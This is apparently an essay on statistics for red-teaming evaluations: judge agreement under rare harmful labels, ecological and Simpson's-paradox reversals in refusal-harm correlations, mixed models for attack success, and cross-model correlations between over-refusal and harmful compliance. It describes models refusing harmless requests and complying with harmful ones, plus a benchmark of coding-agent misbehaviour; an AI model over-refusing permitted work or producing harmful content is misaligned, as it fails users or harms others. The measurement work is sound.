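Of two classifiers that Wan and colleagues compared on the same outputs, one flagged 1.9% and the other 7.7%. With those rates, φ can't exceed √[(0.019 × 0.923) / (0.981 × 0.077)] ≈ 0.48, however well the classifiers agree on which responses are worst, and κ can't exceed about 0.38. A φ of 0.45, moderate by the usual standards, would mean here that the second classifier also flagged nearly all the outputs flagged by the first.

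For this reason, *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes that φ is not a particularly useful measure of dependence between yes/no variables. One alternative is to divide φ by its ceiling. Olivier and Bell (2013) describe this ratio in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*. They caution about using it when the shares diverge, and note that dividing κ by its own maximum gives the same result. For Haiku and GPT-5.4, both ratios are 0.93.

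The ratio ignores differences in strictness, even though these are disagreements about harm. The classifier that flags 7.7% could get the maximum ratio of 1 even though the other classifier rejects three-quarters of its flags. Olivier and Bell prefer the odds ratio, ad/bc, which has no ceiling and is about 202 for the re-scored attempts. However, it becomes infinite when one judge's flags all fall within the other's, so in that case it doesn't show a difference in strictness either.

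Label rates also limit how negative φ can be. If two labels with rates p₁ and p₂ never occur together, φ reaches its minimum of −√[p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))]. This applies to refusal and success labels when no refusal counts as a success. With 90% refusals and 2% successes, φ is only −0.43, even though refusal rules out success.

### When successes are rare

Against a well-defended target model, most attempts fail, and two judges can agree on nearly all of them without agreeing on any success. The invented judge from the first section had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If these stay fixed while harmful responses become rarer, its agreement with the reference labels changes as follows:

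| Share truly harmful | Raw agreement | φ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 88.0% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 89.9% | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Raw agreement rises because the judge is better at recognising harmless responses, and there are more of them. κ falls because chance agreement also rises, from 50% in the top row to 89% in the bottom row. The 178 re-scored attempts are unusually balanced, with about half labelled harmful. If Haiku had labelled only 5% of them harmful, and GPT-5.4 had still flagged the same shares of Haiku's harmful and harmless groups, κ would have been about 0.39 instead of 0.84.

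OpenAI Moderation had a raw agreement of 92.3% with the human labels in Wan and colleagues' data, but a κ of only 0.21. It flagged 13 of the 48 successes and 45 other responses. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with the human labels 95.4% of the time.

Some researchers replace κ with measures that are less sensitive to rare labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ because its labels are deliberately unbalanced. It reports raw agreement (Pₒ), prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK, equal to 2Pₒ − 1) and Gwet's AC1. AC1 has the same form as κ but sets chance agreement at 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two judges' flag rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that AC1 varied less than κ as prevalence changed.

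Stability alone does not make AC1 and PABAK good measures for red-teaming. AC1 rises from 0.70 in the top row of the table to 0.89 in the bottom row. When 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that flags nothing gets an AC1 of 0.99 and a PABAK of 0.98, which is higher than a judge that catches 80% of the harmful responses. Agreement on the easy majority of responses raises both scores, even when the judge misses the rare harmful responses it is meant to find.

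Reporting agreement on each label separately is more informative. In the notation used for φ, positive agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c) and negative agreement is 2d / (2d + b + c). *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting both alongside κ. For OpenAI Moderation, positive agreement is 25% and negative agreement is 96%.

κ is also unstable when one label is rare, because a few responses determine its value. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, had three language models judge whether a weak target model had failed at tasks in reasoning, following instructions and using tools. (The verdicts concern task failure, not harm.) Nearly every verdict was "fail". Pairs of judges agreed on 80–87% of verdicts, but κ was between −0.05 and −0.11.

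The study covers 45 tasks, but these figures fit the 30 tasks of its pilot. In one pair, the first judge passed one response and the second passed three others. If the first judge's pass had been among the second's three, agreement would have been 93% and κ would have been 0.47. Khandelwal argues that a κ near zero here reflects the unbalanced labels and doesn't prove that the judges are independent. That is fair, but the data are also consistent with independence, since independent judges with these pass counts would have no overlap nine times out of ten.

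An even smaller change can matter in a larger sample. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges label a response the same way after translation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement and works for any number of raters. One set had 300 responses to requests for advice or automated decisions, each in six languages, and almost none were refusals.

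| Judge and type of request | Matching refusal labels | α |
|---|---|---|
| Command-A, advice and decisions | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, advice and decisions | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini, advice and decisions | 100% | undefined |
| Command-A, violence and crime | 95.97% | 0.91 |

A single refusal label among 1,800 would produce exactly the values in the first row. Gemini's α implies that it labelled a few responses as refusals and did so fairly consistently across languages. Command-A has a higher α on requests about violence and crime, despite lower raw agreement, because refusals are common there and it usually recognises them in every language.

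The same judge can therefore look reliable in one category and unreliable in another. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misbehaviour by coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash had a κ of 0.85 with human annotators for violations involving file reading. For two rare kinds of violation, κ was −0.01 and −0.02. These values are weak evidence that the judge is bad at detecting such violations, because there were so few to detect.

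Graded scores can also produce a low κ when raters agree closely. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated legal summaries, reports a weighted κ of −0.11 for one quality rating, although the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Most of the ratings fell in one category, so chance agreement was very high.

### Cut-offs and clustered scores

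Dingeto and Leeney count partial successes as harm, which affects both the agreement between judges and their order. If only full successes count, κ rises from 0.84 to 0.91, because the most common disagreement, between failure and partial success, disappears. The order of the judges also reverses. GPT-5.4 finds more harm than Haiku when partial successes count (56% against 52%), but fewer successes when they don't (35% against 37%). Readers can check this in the full three-way table, but couldn't from the single κ of 0.84.

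A cut-off can also lower agreement just by making one judge flag few responses. Wan and colleagues used a judge that scores responses from 1 to 5. When they counted only scores of 5 as successful attacks, the judge's ASR fell from 4.6% to 1.3% and its κ with the human labels fell from 0.65 to 0.31. The human annotator flagged 4.6% of responses, so κ could not have been much above 0.4 under the stricter rule.

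Using the full scores avoids choosing a cut-off, but it doesn't help much if the scores are clustered. Suppose two judges score 100 responses from 0 to 10 and both give 95 of them a 0. To the other five, Judge A gives 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and Judge B gives 9, 8, 7, 6 and 10. Across all 100 responses, Pearson's r is 0.97 and Spearman's ρ is above 0.99, but among the five harmful responses both are exactly 0. The overall correlations are high because the judges agree on which responses are harmful, even though their scores for how harmful those responses are don't correlate.

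## Correlations within responses, across tasks and across models

The rows behind a correlation can be single responses, averages for each task or averages for each target model. "Refusal and harm are correlated" is a different claim in each case:

- Over responses, it means that refusals have higher or lower harm scores than other responses.
- Over tasks, it means that the tasks models refuse more often have higher or lower average harm.
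- Over models, it means that the models that refuse more often have higher or lower average harm.

None of these claims follows from the others, and the correlations can have opposite signs in the same data.

### An example with opposite signs

Suppose Model A refuses 20% of attempts and has a conditional harm (the average harm score of its non-refusals) of 0.3. Model B refuses 50% and has a conditional harm of 0.8. Every refusal scores 0, so mean harm is (1 − refusal rate) × conditional harm. This gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for Model A and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for Model B. Model B has the higher mean harm even though it refuses more often.

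A model that refuses more often has the higher overall harm score whenever its conditional harm is high enough to outweigh its extra refusals. Model A answers 1.6 times as often as Model B (80% against 50%), but Model B's answers are about 2.7 times as harmful.

The same averages could come from two tasks with equal numbers of attempts:

| Target model | Task | Refusal rate | Conditional harm | Mean harm |
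|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fake news story | 10% | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| A | False accusation letter | 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| B | Fake news story | 40% | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| B | False accusation letter | 60% | 0.8 | 0.32 |

If the scores of each model's non-refusals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlations between refusal and harm are:

| Rows | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Responses from Model A | −0.56 |
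| Responses from Model B | −0.94 |
| All responses | −0.68 |
| Two task averages | −1 |
| Two model averages | +1 |

The last two values are each calculated from two points, which always lie on a straight line, so only their signs are informative. The letter has more refusals and less harm than the fake news story, whereas Model B has more refusals and more harm than Model A.

### The ecological fallacy

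*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) found a similar reversal in the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 across individuals, but −0.526 across states. The negative correlation can happen if immigrants tended to live in states where most native-born people could read. Drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations between group averages is now called the ecological fallacy.

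An equation in Robinson's paper links the levels. Rearranged and applied to responses grouped by target model, it is:

r = η₁η₂ × r_between + √((1 − η₁²)(1 − η₂²)) × r_within

Here r is the correlation over all responses, r_between is the correlation of the model averages, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each model's average from its responses. η₁² is the share of the variance in refusal that lies between models, and η₂² is the same share for harm.

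In the example, only 10% of the variance in refusal and 5% of the variance in harm lie between the two models. The equation gives a pooled correlation of 0.07 × 1 + 0.92 × (−0.81) ≈ −0.68. The perfect positive correlation between models adds only 0.07 to this total, so someone who looked only at the pooled responses would miss it.

Averaging can also produce a strong correlation when there is almost none in the individual data. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a commentary on an epidemiological study, gives an invented example with 16 individuals in four groups. The correlation is −0.07 across individuals but 0.998 across the group averages, because averaging removes the variation within groups.

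The response-level correlation is not always the right one to use. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a belief among epidemiologists that associations between individuals are inherently more truthful than those between groups. A company choosing between target models needs to know how the models differ, which the correlation over responses does not measure.

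### Simpson's paradox

The four rows of the task table also show Simpson's paradox, in which an association in pooled data has the opposite sign in every subgroup. The correlation between refusal rate and mean harm is +0.36 across the four rows but −1 within each model. This reversal is closely related to, but distinct from, the ecological fallacy, which is a mistaken inference from group averages to individuals.

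*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports a correlation that changed sign when results from three language models were pooled. The study, on African languages, compared a measure of how similarly a model represents two languages with how well the model's ability to recognise names transferred from one to the other. Spearman's ρ was +0.37, +0.51 and +0.60 within the individual models, but −0.18 over all 396 combinations of model and language pair. The pooled correlation was negative because the model with the highest average similarity had the lowest average recognition score.

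Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that such reversals are more common than published reports suggest. They cite a simulation in which 1.67% of random tables with three yes/no variables had a complete reversal. However, if every refusal scores 0 for harm, the correlation between refusal and harm across individual responses cannot be positive, so a reversal can appear only when responses are averaged.

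### Capability as a common cause

Refusal rates and conditional harm can be positively correlated across models because a third property, such as capability, affects both. A more capable model can write more useful answers to harmful requests, which raises its conditional harm. If developers also give their most capable models more safety training, those models will refuse more often. Refusal rates and conditional harm would then rise together, even though refusing more often does not make a model's answers more harmful.

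Kievit and colleagues describe a parallel in psychology. People who answer test questions faster tend to be more accurate, probably because both depend on general ability. But when one person speeds up, their accuracy usually falls.

A model's capability affects many measurements at once. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) tested models on 19 kinds of causal-reasoning task and found that scores on different tasks correlated positively across models, with two exceptions. Differences in capability could also produce a positive correlation between two harm scores, so such a correlation is weak evidence that both scores measure harmfulness specifically.

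A researcher can adjust a regression for capability, measured for example by performance on the harmless versions of AgentHarm's tasks. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, explain that adjusting for another variable can strengthen, weaken or reverse an association. The unadjusted correlation describes which of the released models produce more harm, while the adjusted one compares models of similar capability. The adjustment is imperfect because a model that refuses harmless tasks will look less capable than it is.

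### A mixed model for attack success

A correlation of averages ignores how many attempts each average is based on. A logistic mixed model uses every attempt and allows for attempts on the same task, or against the same target model, having similar outcomes. For attempt k on task i against target model j:

logit P(successᵢⱼₖ) = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ

The logit of a probability P is its log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). β₀ is the log-odds of success for an average task and an average target model, uᵢ is the amount by which task i raises or lowers the log-odds, and vⱼ is the corresponding amount for target model j. The regression treats the u and v values as random effects, drawn from separate normal distributions with mean 0 and variances σᵤ² and σᵥ². These effects are "crossed" when every target model gets the same tasks.

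Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, used a regression of this kind on 52,272 human ratings. They gave 363 adversarial scenarios to four target models, in English and Mexican Spanish and with and without images. Their regression had random effects for scenarios and annotators, and an ordinary coefficient for each target model. This is a sensible choice because four models are too few to give a good estimate of the variance across a wider population.

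The scenarios had a standard deviation of 1.74 in the log-odds of success. If an average scenario succeeds 10% of the time, a scenario one standard deviation above average succeeds about 39% of the time, and a scenario one standard deviation below average succeeds about 2% of the time. Ford and colleagues conclude that the choice of scenario matters more than the choice of model. Their harm ratings support this, since the standard deviation was 1.80 between scenarios, while the reported odds ratios imply about 1.0 between the four models. An ASR therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the benchmark.

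The intraclass correlation expresses the similarity within a group as a share of the variance. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 research papers. They calculated:

ICC = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + π²/3)

σᵤ² is the variance between papers, and π²/3 (about 3.29) is the variance of the logistic distribution, which represents the variation between criticisms of the same paper. The ICC was between 0.25 and 0.29 for their three quality ratings.

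The variance between attack prompts can be larger. An earlier study by Van Doren and Ford, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), reports a variance of 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for annotators, so prompts account for 3.67 / (3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29), or about 50%. In two experiments in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), the prompts had standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.64, so they account for 15% and 11%. These shares leave out the variance explained by each regression's other predictors, so they are only roughly comparable.

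The equation assumes that a task changes the log-odds by the same amount for every target model. Ford and colleagues found that this kind of assumption fails for language. Pixtral Large's ASR was 50.5% in English and 32.0% in Spanish, whereas Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, making it the higher of the two in Spanish. Adding a term wᵢⱼ for each combination of task and target model allows a task's effect to vary between models in a similar way. Estimating this term requires several attempts per combination.

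### Separating refusal between and within models

To include refusal in the regression, a researcher can split each refusal rate into two parts:

logit P(successᵢⱼₖ) = β₀ + β_B(R̄ⱼ − R̄) + β_W(Rᵢⱼ − R̄ⱼ) + uᵢ + vⱼ

Rᵢⱼ is target model j's refusal rate on task i, R̄ⱼ is its average over tasks, and R̄ is the average over all the models. The coefficients have separate meanings:

- β_B compares target models. If it is positive, attacks succeed more often against models that refuse more overall.
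- β_W compares tasks for the same target model. If it is negative, attacks succeed less often on tasks that the model refuses more than its own average.

A difference of 10 percentage points in refusal rate multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.1 × β). Using the unsplit rate Rᵢⱼ would mix the two comparisons in one coefficient.

This regression has a serious problem when the refusal rates and the successes come from the same attempts. If no refusal counts as a success, refusing more lowers the success rate by definition. The four rows of the task table show the effect, with ordinary linear regression in place of logistic regression because the outcome is a harm score:

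| Outcome | Change per 10 points of refusal, between models | Change per 10 points of refusal, within models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm, with refusals as 0 | +0.053 | −0.055 |
| Conditional harm | +0.167 | 0 |

Within each model, the task with more refusals has lower mean harm, but conditional harm is the same for both tasks. The value of −0.055 comes entirely from the extra zeros that refusals add, and equals −0.1 times the average conditional harm of 0.55.

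Using each response's refusal flag to predict its success is even worse. If no flagged response is a success, a more negative coefficient always fits the data better, so no best finite value exists. Depending on the software, the output may be an error, a huge coefficient with a huge standard error, or a value that depends mainly on the analyst's prior assumptions. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* has a related problem, because one of its image conditions produced no successes against Claude, and it reports the resulting large contrast as descriptive only.

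Regressing refusal on success has the same problem as regressing success on refusal. In the bilingual study by Ford and colleagues, a success is any response with a harm rating above 1, and annotators could mark a response as a refusal only if they rated it 1. The refusal rate therefore cannot exceed 100% minus the ASR, a maximum of 88.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.8% for Pixtral Large. A regression across the models would partly reflect these limits.

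The two-part analysis avoids the problem by including only non-refusals in the outcome. β_B then shows whether models that refuse more often give more harmful answers when they do answer. One can also measure refusal on plain requests and success under attack, which tests whether ordinary refusals predict resistance to attacks. Measuring refusal on a random half of the attacks and success on the other half isn't enough, because refusals still lower the success rate in both halves.

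β_B also requires variation between target models that the regression hasn't already explained. A model's average refusal rate is the same for all of its attempts, so a separate coefficient for each model would leave nothing for β_B to estimate. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* had a similar difficulty when it replaced its image conditions with numerical image properties. The properties were constant within each condition, and the fit became nearly unusable.

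### Resampling tasks and models

The usual confidence interval for a correlation assumes independent rows, which is unrealistic for attempts on the same task. A cluster bootstrap accounts for the dependence by resampling whole groups of rows. Kim and colleagues drew 82 papers at random with replacement from their set of 82, recalculated their estimate from all the data in the drawn papers, and repeated both steps 10,000 times. They used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these estimates as a 95% interval.

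For red-teaming, the groups can be tasks or target models:

- Resampling tasks, with every attempt on a drawn task included, shows how much the correlation might change with a different benchmark and the same models.
- Resampling target models shows how much it might change with different models and the same tasks.
- Resampling both in each round accounts for both sources of uncertainty, and is appropriate for a general claim about language models and harmful requests.

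The bootstrap over target models fails when there are very few models, and more attempts per model would not help. With four models, about a third of the resamples contain only two distinct ones, so the correlation between per-model averages is −1 or +1 unless the two models tie on one of the measures. Another 1.6% contain a single model repeated four times, which leaves the correlation undefined.

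### Fisher intervals and related models

An approximate interval for a correlation across models can come from Fisher's z-transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For n independent models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting both limits back to correlations, gives a 95% interval.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit with more than 7.1 million responses, reports a correlation of −0.032 between two failure rates across 21 models. Fisher's z is also −0.032, with a standard error of 1/√18 ≈ 0.236. Its 95% limits are −0.494 and 0.430, which convert to correlations of −0.46 and 0.41. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship and with a moderate one in either direction. The interval is wide because the correlation has only 21 data points, even though the millions of responses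 make each model's rates precise.

For a correlation of zero, a confidence interval of about ±0.2 would require 97 models. With four models, even a correlation of 0.95 has a confidence interval from −0.13 to almost 1.

These intervals are too narrow if some of the models are related. Nine of the models in the audit are versions of Llama or Qwen, and models from one family may share training data and safety training. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and harmful compliance varied less within families than between them, although the difference was not statistically significant with so few generations per family. If the 21 models provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval would widen to between −0.65 and 0.61.

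Resampling whole families accounts for the similarity of models within each family. Averaging the models in each family also avoids counting near-duplicates separately, but it changes the level of analysis again. In Robinson's data, merging the states into nine larger divisions strengthened the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy from −0.526 to −0.619. A correlation across families may similarly be stronger than one across individual models.

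### Models near 0% or 100%

Correlations become weaker and less stable when the models differ little on one of the measures. Statisticians call this restricted range. If a correlation is r in a wide population, and a study includes only models whose refusal rates have u times the usual standard deviation, the expected correlation is:

r_restricted = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = −0.7 and u = 1/3, the result is −0.31. The formula assumes a linear relationship with the same scatter everywhere, which is doubtful for rates close to 0% or 100%, where scores have little room to vary.

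An ASR near 0% or 100% can also hide real differences between models. If no attack succeeds in 200 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Two models with true rates of 0.1% and 1% could therefore both score 0%, although one is ten times as vulnerable. A mixed-effects model handles such data better than a correlation of rates, because it accounts for 0 successes in 20,000 attempts being stronger evidence of a low rate than 0 in 200.

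In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, every model had a harmful compliance rate of 0.00% on BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts, so any correlation with that rate is undefined. On ToxiGen, which contains hate speech, all but five models had a rate below 0.25%. The published rates give a correlation of 0.72 between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Without Airavata-7B, it falls to 0.43. A scatter plot would show that the correlation depends heavily on this one model, which can't be seen from the coefficient alone.

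The judge can also restrict the range. For the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the average ASR was close to 100% when scored with a phrase list and close to 0% when scored with a prompted judge. Models can't differ much when the average is that close to either limit, so two judges could show a weak correlation even if they rank the models similarly.

### Large correlation matrices

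Studies with many measures often report the correlation between every pair. Since m measures make m(m − 1)/2 pairs, the 19 causal-reasoning tasks make 171, and the 38 dimensions in the current version of Petri make 703.

If none of Petri's dimensions were really correlated across models, about 35 of the 703 pairs would pass the usual 5% significance test. With 21 independent models, the strongest correlation would typically be around 0.65 in absolute value by chance alone. Picking out that correlation afterwards and reporting its ordinary p-value would make it look like a clear finding.

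The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 703 pairs and 21 models, a correlation would need an absolute value above about 0.75 to be significant, so the test would miss many real relationships. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any. Testing only a few correlations chosen before seeing the data also avoids missing many of these relationships, but neither this nor correcting the threshold removes the influence of a common cause such as capability.

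## Refusal and harmful compliance compared across models

A model can fail by refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) or by giving harmful content in response to harmful requests (harmful compliance). The two rates are measured on different prompts, so the scoring doesn't link them the way it links refusal and harm scores for the same attempt. If safety training mainly makes models more cautious, the models with the most over-refusal should have the least harmful compliance. Two large studies found almost no such relationship, and a third found a strong one.

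### Three published correlations

Al Hasan and Biswas ran open-weight models on existing sets of prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B classified each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that led to unsafe compliance. They report a correlation of −0.032 between the two rates across 21 models. They also publish rates for 22 models on OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The correlation calculated from those rates is also −0.032 without Llama-3.3-70B, and −0.024 with it.

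Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated robot that looks after hospital patients. They used 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another patient's medication, and a harmless rewrite of each. The judge, GPT-5.4, recorded a violation if a response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. It also rated responses to the harmless instructions from 1 to 5 for unhelpfulness, and a 4 or 5 counted as over-refusal. Spearman's ρ between the violation rate and the over-refusal rate was −0.099 (p = 0.41).

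Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report a strong correlation (ρ = 0.836) between models' safety scores and over-refusal rates in *SSP-Bench*, a system that generates new test prompts instead of reusing a fixed set. They describe this as a tendency of models that refuse more harmful prompts to refuse more harmless ones too. However, the safety score counts safe answers to harmful prompts as well as refusals. It therefore equals 100% minus the harmful compliance rate, so the correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal is −0.836.

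Deniz and colleagues tested 24 models but don't state how many the correlation covers. Their published scores give a correlation of 0.77 for all 24 models and 0.836 for the 20 outside Google's Gemma 3 family. The sample size is probably 20, because two related analyses in the paper use 190 pairs of models, the number of pairs among 20.

| Study | Models | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Over-refusal with harmful compliance | Approximate 95% interval |
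|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | 80,359 | 655 | −0.03 (Pearson) | −0.46 to 0.41 |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72 | 270 | 270 | −0.10 (Spearman) | −0.32 to 0.14 |
| Deniz and colleagues | probably 20 | 684 | 1,768 | −0.84 (Spearman) | −0.93 to −0.62 |

The intervals, calculated with Fisher's method, are too narrow because many of the models are related, including 17 versions of Llama in the second row and five versions of Qwen 3.5 in the last. Even so, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between −0.84 and the other two values.

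### Strictness and discernment

A simple model from signal detection theory shows how both kinds of result can arise. Suppose a language model estimates how harmful each request looks and refuses if the estimate is above a threshold. The estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless requests and higher for harmful ones. The distance between the two means is the language model's discernment, or how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold sets its strictness, and a lower threshold means more refusals. In this invented example, every harmful request that isn't refused leads to harmful compliance.

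| Invented model | Discernment | Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 1 | 16% | 2% |
| Middling | 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| Permissive | 3 | 2 | 2% | 16% |
| Undiscerning | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Discerning | 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

The first three models differ only in strictness, and the correlation between their two failure rates is −0.92. The undiscerning, middling and discerning models each have equal rates of both failures, so the correlation across those three is +1. Across all five models, the correlation is 0.02. Each model would still reduce its harmful compliance by refusing more, so a correlation near zero across models doesn't rule out a trade-off within each model.

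Al Hasan and Biswas's results on OR-Bench include a real model of each extreme type:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Similar invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | Cautious |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | Permissive |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | Undiscerning |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | Discerning |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that safety has two dimensions and that no single number can summarise it. The results from these four models support that conclusion, but not the further claim that the two failure rates "do not trade off in any predictable way", because a predictable trade-off within each model could produce the same scatter.

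If models from one developer have similar discernment and differ mainly in strictness, the trade-off should be visible within a family. Nakao and Takemoto found ρ = −0.893 among seven Claude models (approximate 95% interval −0.98 to −0.43) and ρ = −0.821 among seven Gemini models (−0.97 to −0.18). The intervals are wide because each family has only seven models. They ran this analysis after noticing that some versions in these families refused unusually often, so the result needs confirmation on other models.

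They also report a result that the threshold model can't explain. They added reminders to be a responsible AI to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. For one of these, medgemma-4b-it, the rate of over-refusal (refusing harmless instructions) rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. Yet none of the 17 violation rates fell below 71.9%, so medgemma-4b-it still committed violations on most of the harmful instructions. Either it refused harmless instructions more often than harmful ones, or the judge found violations in responses that also refused.

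### Outliers and prompt sets

The correlation of −0.032 depends heavily on Airavata-7B, whose over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. Without it, the correlation on OR-Bench is −0.40, with an interval from −0.71 to 0.05. Spearman's ρ, which limits the influence of extreme values, is −0.31 with all 21 models included. There is no good reason to exclude Airavata, but a correlation that changes this much when one model is removed is weak evidence that over-refusal and harmful compliance are unrelated.

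The choice of prompts matters even more. Al Hasan and Biswas also tested the models on XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and on ToxiGen, whose prompts concern demographic groups. Their published rates for the same 21 models give:

| Prompt set | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | r, all 21 models | r without Airavata-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 80,359 | 655 | −0.03 | −0.40 |
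| XSTest | 250 | 200 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| ToxiGen | 125,279 | 125,672 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The positive correlation on ToxiGen comes largely from a few models with high rates of both refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata refused 50% of the harmless prompts and had the highest harmful compliance rate, 4.22%. Jais-7B refused 31% and had a harmful compliance rate of 2.38%. Differences in discernment would produce this pattern. Most other models almost never complied with harmful prompts, so differences in strictness had little room to affect that rate.

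A similar lack of spread affects XSTest, where 11 of the 21 models had no harmful compliance. Lack of spread can't explain the weak correlation in the robot study, where violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The over-refusal rates in that study were more tightly clustered, with 44 of the 72 models below 10%, but a rank correlation is less sensitive to such clustering than Pearson's r.

Over-refusal rates depend on the prompts used to measure them, so a correlation between over-refusal and anything else is specific to a set of prompts. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in XSTest, while the German model Teuken-7B refused 4.62% in OR-Bench and 11.11% in XSTest. Deniz and colleagues compared models' scores on their own harmless prompts with published scores on the same two sets, and found correlations of ρ = 0.779 for OR-Bench and ρ = −0.246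 for XSTest.

SSP-Bench's method of choosing prompts may help explain its strong correlation. The system generates candidate prompts, scores them on a panel of models, and favours those on which about half the panel succeeds. This widens the differences between models. Safety scores ranged from 51.7% for Llama-3.3-70B to 99.4% for GPT-120B, and over-refusal ranged from 0% to 32%. The panel included none of the models in the final comparison, so those models' answers didn't affect which prompts were chosen.

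The harmful and harmless prompts in SSP-Bench can also be very similar. One prompt from its safety generator is a request for a stand-up routine that "lightly teases cultural quirks without offending". A model gets credit for safety if it refuses this, but is penalized for refusing an equally mild request in the over-refusal test. Two annotators checked 200 of the safety prompts and agreed on 93.5% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about borderline cases. Deniz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of prompt share too many surface features for current models to tell them apart. In terms of the threshold model, discernment would then be low for every model, and most of the differences between models would come from strictness.

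The choice of models may also matter. SSP-Bench compared mostly large or recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude-4.5, whereas the audit included many older 7-billion-parameter models of uneven quality. If SSP-Bench's models varied less in discernment, the negative correlation would be stronger. The Gemma 3 models fit this explanation, since they combined fairly high safety scores with very little over-refusal, and including them weakens the correlation from −0.84 to −0.77. Testing the audit's models on SSP-Bench's prompts would help separate the effect of the models from that of the prompts.

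### What counts as a safe response

On a harmful prompt, a model can refuse, answer safely or comply harmfully. If these are the only three labels, then:

harmful compliance rate = 100% − refusal rate − safe answer rate

A model can avoid harmful compliance without refusing, by correcting a false premise or giving only general information. The refusal rate on harmful prompts is therefore an imperfect measure of safety, and it is also distinct from the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

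Differences in how tests define safety can change the sign of a correlation. Deniz and colleagues compared SSP-Bench's safety scores with those of aiXamine, a public leaderboard that averages nine tests. Seven test whether models refuse harmful prompts, and the other two apply content-moderation tools to the models' output. SSP-Bench's scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.670 with the average of the refusal tests, −0.121 with the average of the moderation tests, and −0.016 with the average of all nine.

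Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% for safety in SSP-Bench but only about 42% on the test that uses OpenAI's moderation tool. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to refusals, which leave little text for the tool to flag, but that should raise a score based on the absence of flagged text. It is more plausible that the tool flags refusals that mention the harmful subject, as Wan and colleagues found with bombs, or that it checks Qwen's visible reasoning as well as the final answer. In SSP-Bench's privacy tests, that reasoning sometimes repeated personal details that the final answer withheld.

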